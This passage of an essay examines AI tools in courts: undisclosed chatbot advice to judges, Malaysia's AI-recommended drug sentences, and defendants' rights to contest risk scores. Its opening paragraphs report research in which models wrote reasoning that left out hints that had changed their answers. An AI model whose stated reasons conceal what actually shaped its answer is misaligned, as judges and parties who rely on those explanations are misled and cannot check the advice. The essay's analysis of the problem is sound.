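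In the same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, some of which included a hint about the answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning read as if the model had reached its answer some other way.

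A judge can also give a hint, for example by typing "I am inclined to dismiss this claim, but please analyse it". The model's answer may then recommend dismissal and give legal reasons without mentioning her inclination. Both models are old by now, and newer ones may mention such influences in their answers more often. But Vardi and Sedoc's 2026 tests of stated confidence showed that a model's statements about itself still need checking.

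People, including judges, also invent reasons for decisions they have already made. A judge should therefore treat a model's reasons as arguments, not as a report of how it reached its answer. She can check whether a cited case supports the conclusion, even if that case played no part in how the model chose its answer. To find out what influenced the model, she has to change the question, for example by removing her own opinion. If the recommendation then flips, her opinion influenced it, and the written explanation left that out.

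### Advice that the parties never hear about

In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court reviewed a death sentence based partly on a confidential section of a presentence report. Neither side's lawyers had seen that section. The leading opinion held that the sentence violated due process because it relied on information that the defendant "had no opportunity to deny or explain". A Wisconsin court later applied the same principle to lesser penalties. In *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin distinguished both cases because Loomis had seen his scores.

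A private conversation with a chatbot is closer to *Gardner* than to *Loomis*. Suppose a warehouse worker has been off work for a year with a back injury, and Judge Brook is hearing his claim. Brook asks a chatbot how long such injuries last, and it answers that most people recover within six weeks, so he decides that the worker is exaggerating. The worker's doctor could have explained in a sentence why this injury was different, but nobody told her about the chatbot's answer.

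The American Bar Association's model code for judges, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own, including online. If a judge wants written advice on the law from an outside expert, she has to notify the parties first and let them respond. These rules weren't written with chatbots in mind, but the reasons for them also apply to advice from a chatbot. The parties can correct a mistake only if they know about it, and they know more about their own case than the judge does.

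Chubut's highest court took the opposite view when it compared AI tools to textbooks, which a judge doesn't have to list. The comparison is reasonable for a search that leads her to a published case, because the case appears in her ruling and the losing side can challenge it. It is much weaker for a chatbot's opinion about a witness, an injury or a sentence. Anyone can open the same textbook, but the chatbot wrote its answer in response to what one judge typed and might answer differently tomorrow.

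The remedy is for the judge to show the parties the question and the system's answer before deciding, and to give them time to reply. Requiring this for every search would waste time, so the duty should cover only advice about facts, risk or the outcome. If the judge discloses the exchange only in the ruling, as Padilla did in Colombia, the parties can appeal but can no longer change the judge's mind.

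### Malaysia's recommended sentences

In February 2020 a magistrate's court in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah, used an AI system to help sentence drug offenders. The judiciary had developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems, using details from the courts' own case records, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice*. Officials stress that the system only guides judges. But it recommends a prison term, whereas Wisconsin's court barred judges from using COMPAS to decide how severe a sentence should be.

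The defence lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected at once. SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Sentenced 2 Drug Accused Using Artificial Intelligence* quotes him telling the magistrate that the court "should confine its mind to materials available in the court". He feared the recommendation would affect her thinking and argued that using it breached the constitutional rights to liberty and equal treatment.

SoyaCincau (2020), a Malaysian technology site, reports that the magistrate went ahead and gave one man 12 months, two more than the system recommended, and followed its recommendation of nine months in another case the same day. It adds that the constitutional argument would go to the High Court, where the defence was expected to appeal.

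She didn't feel bound by the ten-month recommendation, since she departed from it, but it may still have affected her sentence. She might have chosen 15 months or eight if she had never seen it. The court would have better evidence of this effect if magistrates wrote down a provisional sentence before opening the recommendation, or if only some magistrates were shown it.

Ismail could object because the court used the system openly, but he lacked the material for a more specific argument. Since the system learned from past cases, the defence should be able to see those most like his and argue that they involved larger quantities of drugs or worse criminal records. By 2022 the government was running a nationwide trial of such tools, and The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reported that it still wasn't entirely clear how the courts would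 use them.

### Is a defendant owed more than the judge needs?

To decide how much weight to give a system's score, a judge needs to know how often its scores are wrong for people like the defendant. If independent tests show that the scores are right in 90 of 100 similar cases, she has good reason to take them seriously. But a defendant who believes he is one of the other ten needs a way to show that his score is wrong, so he is owed more than the accuracy figure the judge needs.

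A defendant needs to see the system's advice before the judge decides, along with the inputs and the published test results. He isn't automatically owed the source code, because most defendants couldn't use it and many of the mistakes that matter are in the facts about them. If he disputes an input, staff should rerun the tool with that input changed and tell him the new score. If he has evidence that the formula itself is unsound, his expert should be able to examine it, under a protective order if necessary. A defendant who can't afford an expert will need the court to pay for one in order to use this right.

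One objection is that nobody can examine a judge's mind either. Rudin and colleagues themselves call a judge's discretion a black box. If courts demanded so much of software that they stopped using it, defendants would again depend on a judge's private estimate of risk, which may be less consistent and more biased. But courts can use software that isn't secret, such as the PSA, whose points are public. Rudin and colleagues see no evidence that COMPAS predicts better than tools whose formulas anyone can read, so courts would lose little by avoiding secret formulas, at least for risk scores.

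A defendant needs the means to contest a secret risk score even if the policy is to use it only in his favor, for example to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Virginia tried to use risk scores mainly in this way, but its judges also gave longer sentences to people with high scores. Once a judge expects people who deserve leniency to have low scores, a high score counts against the defendant, whatever the policy's purpose.
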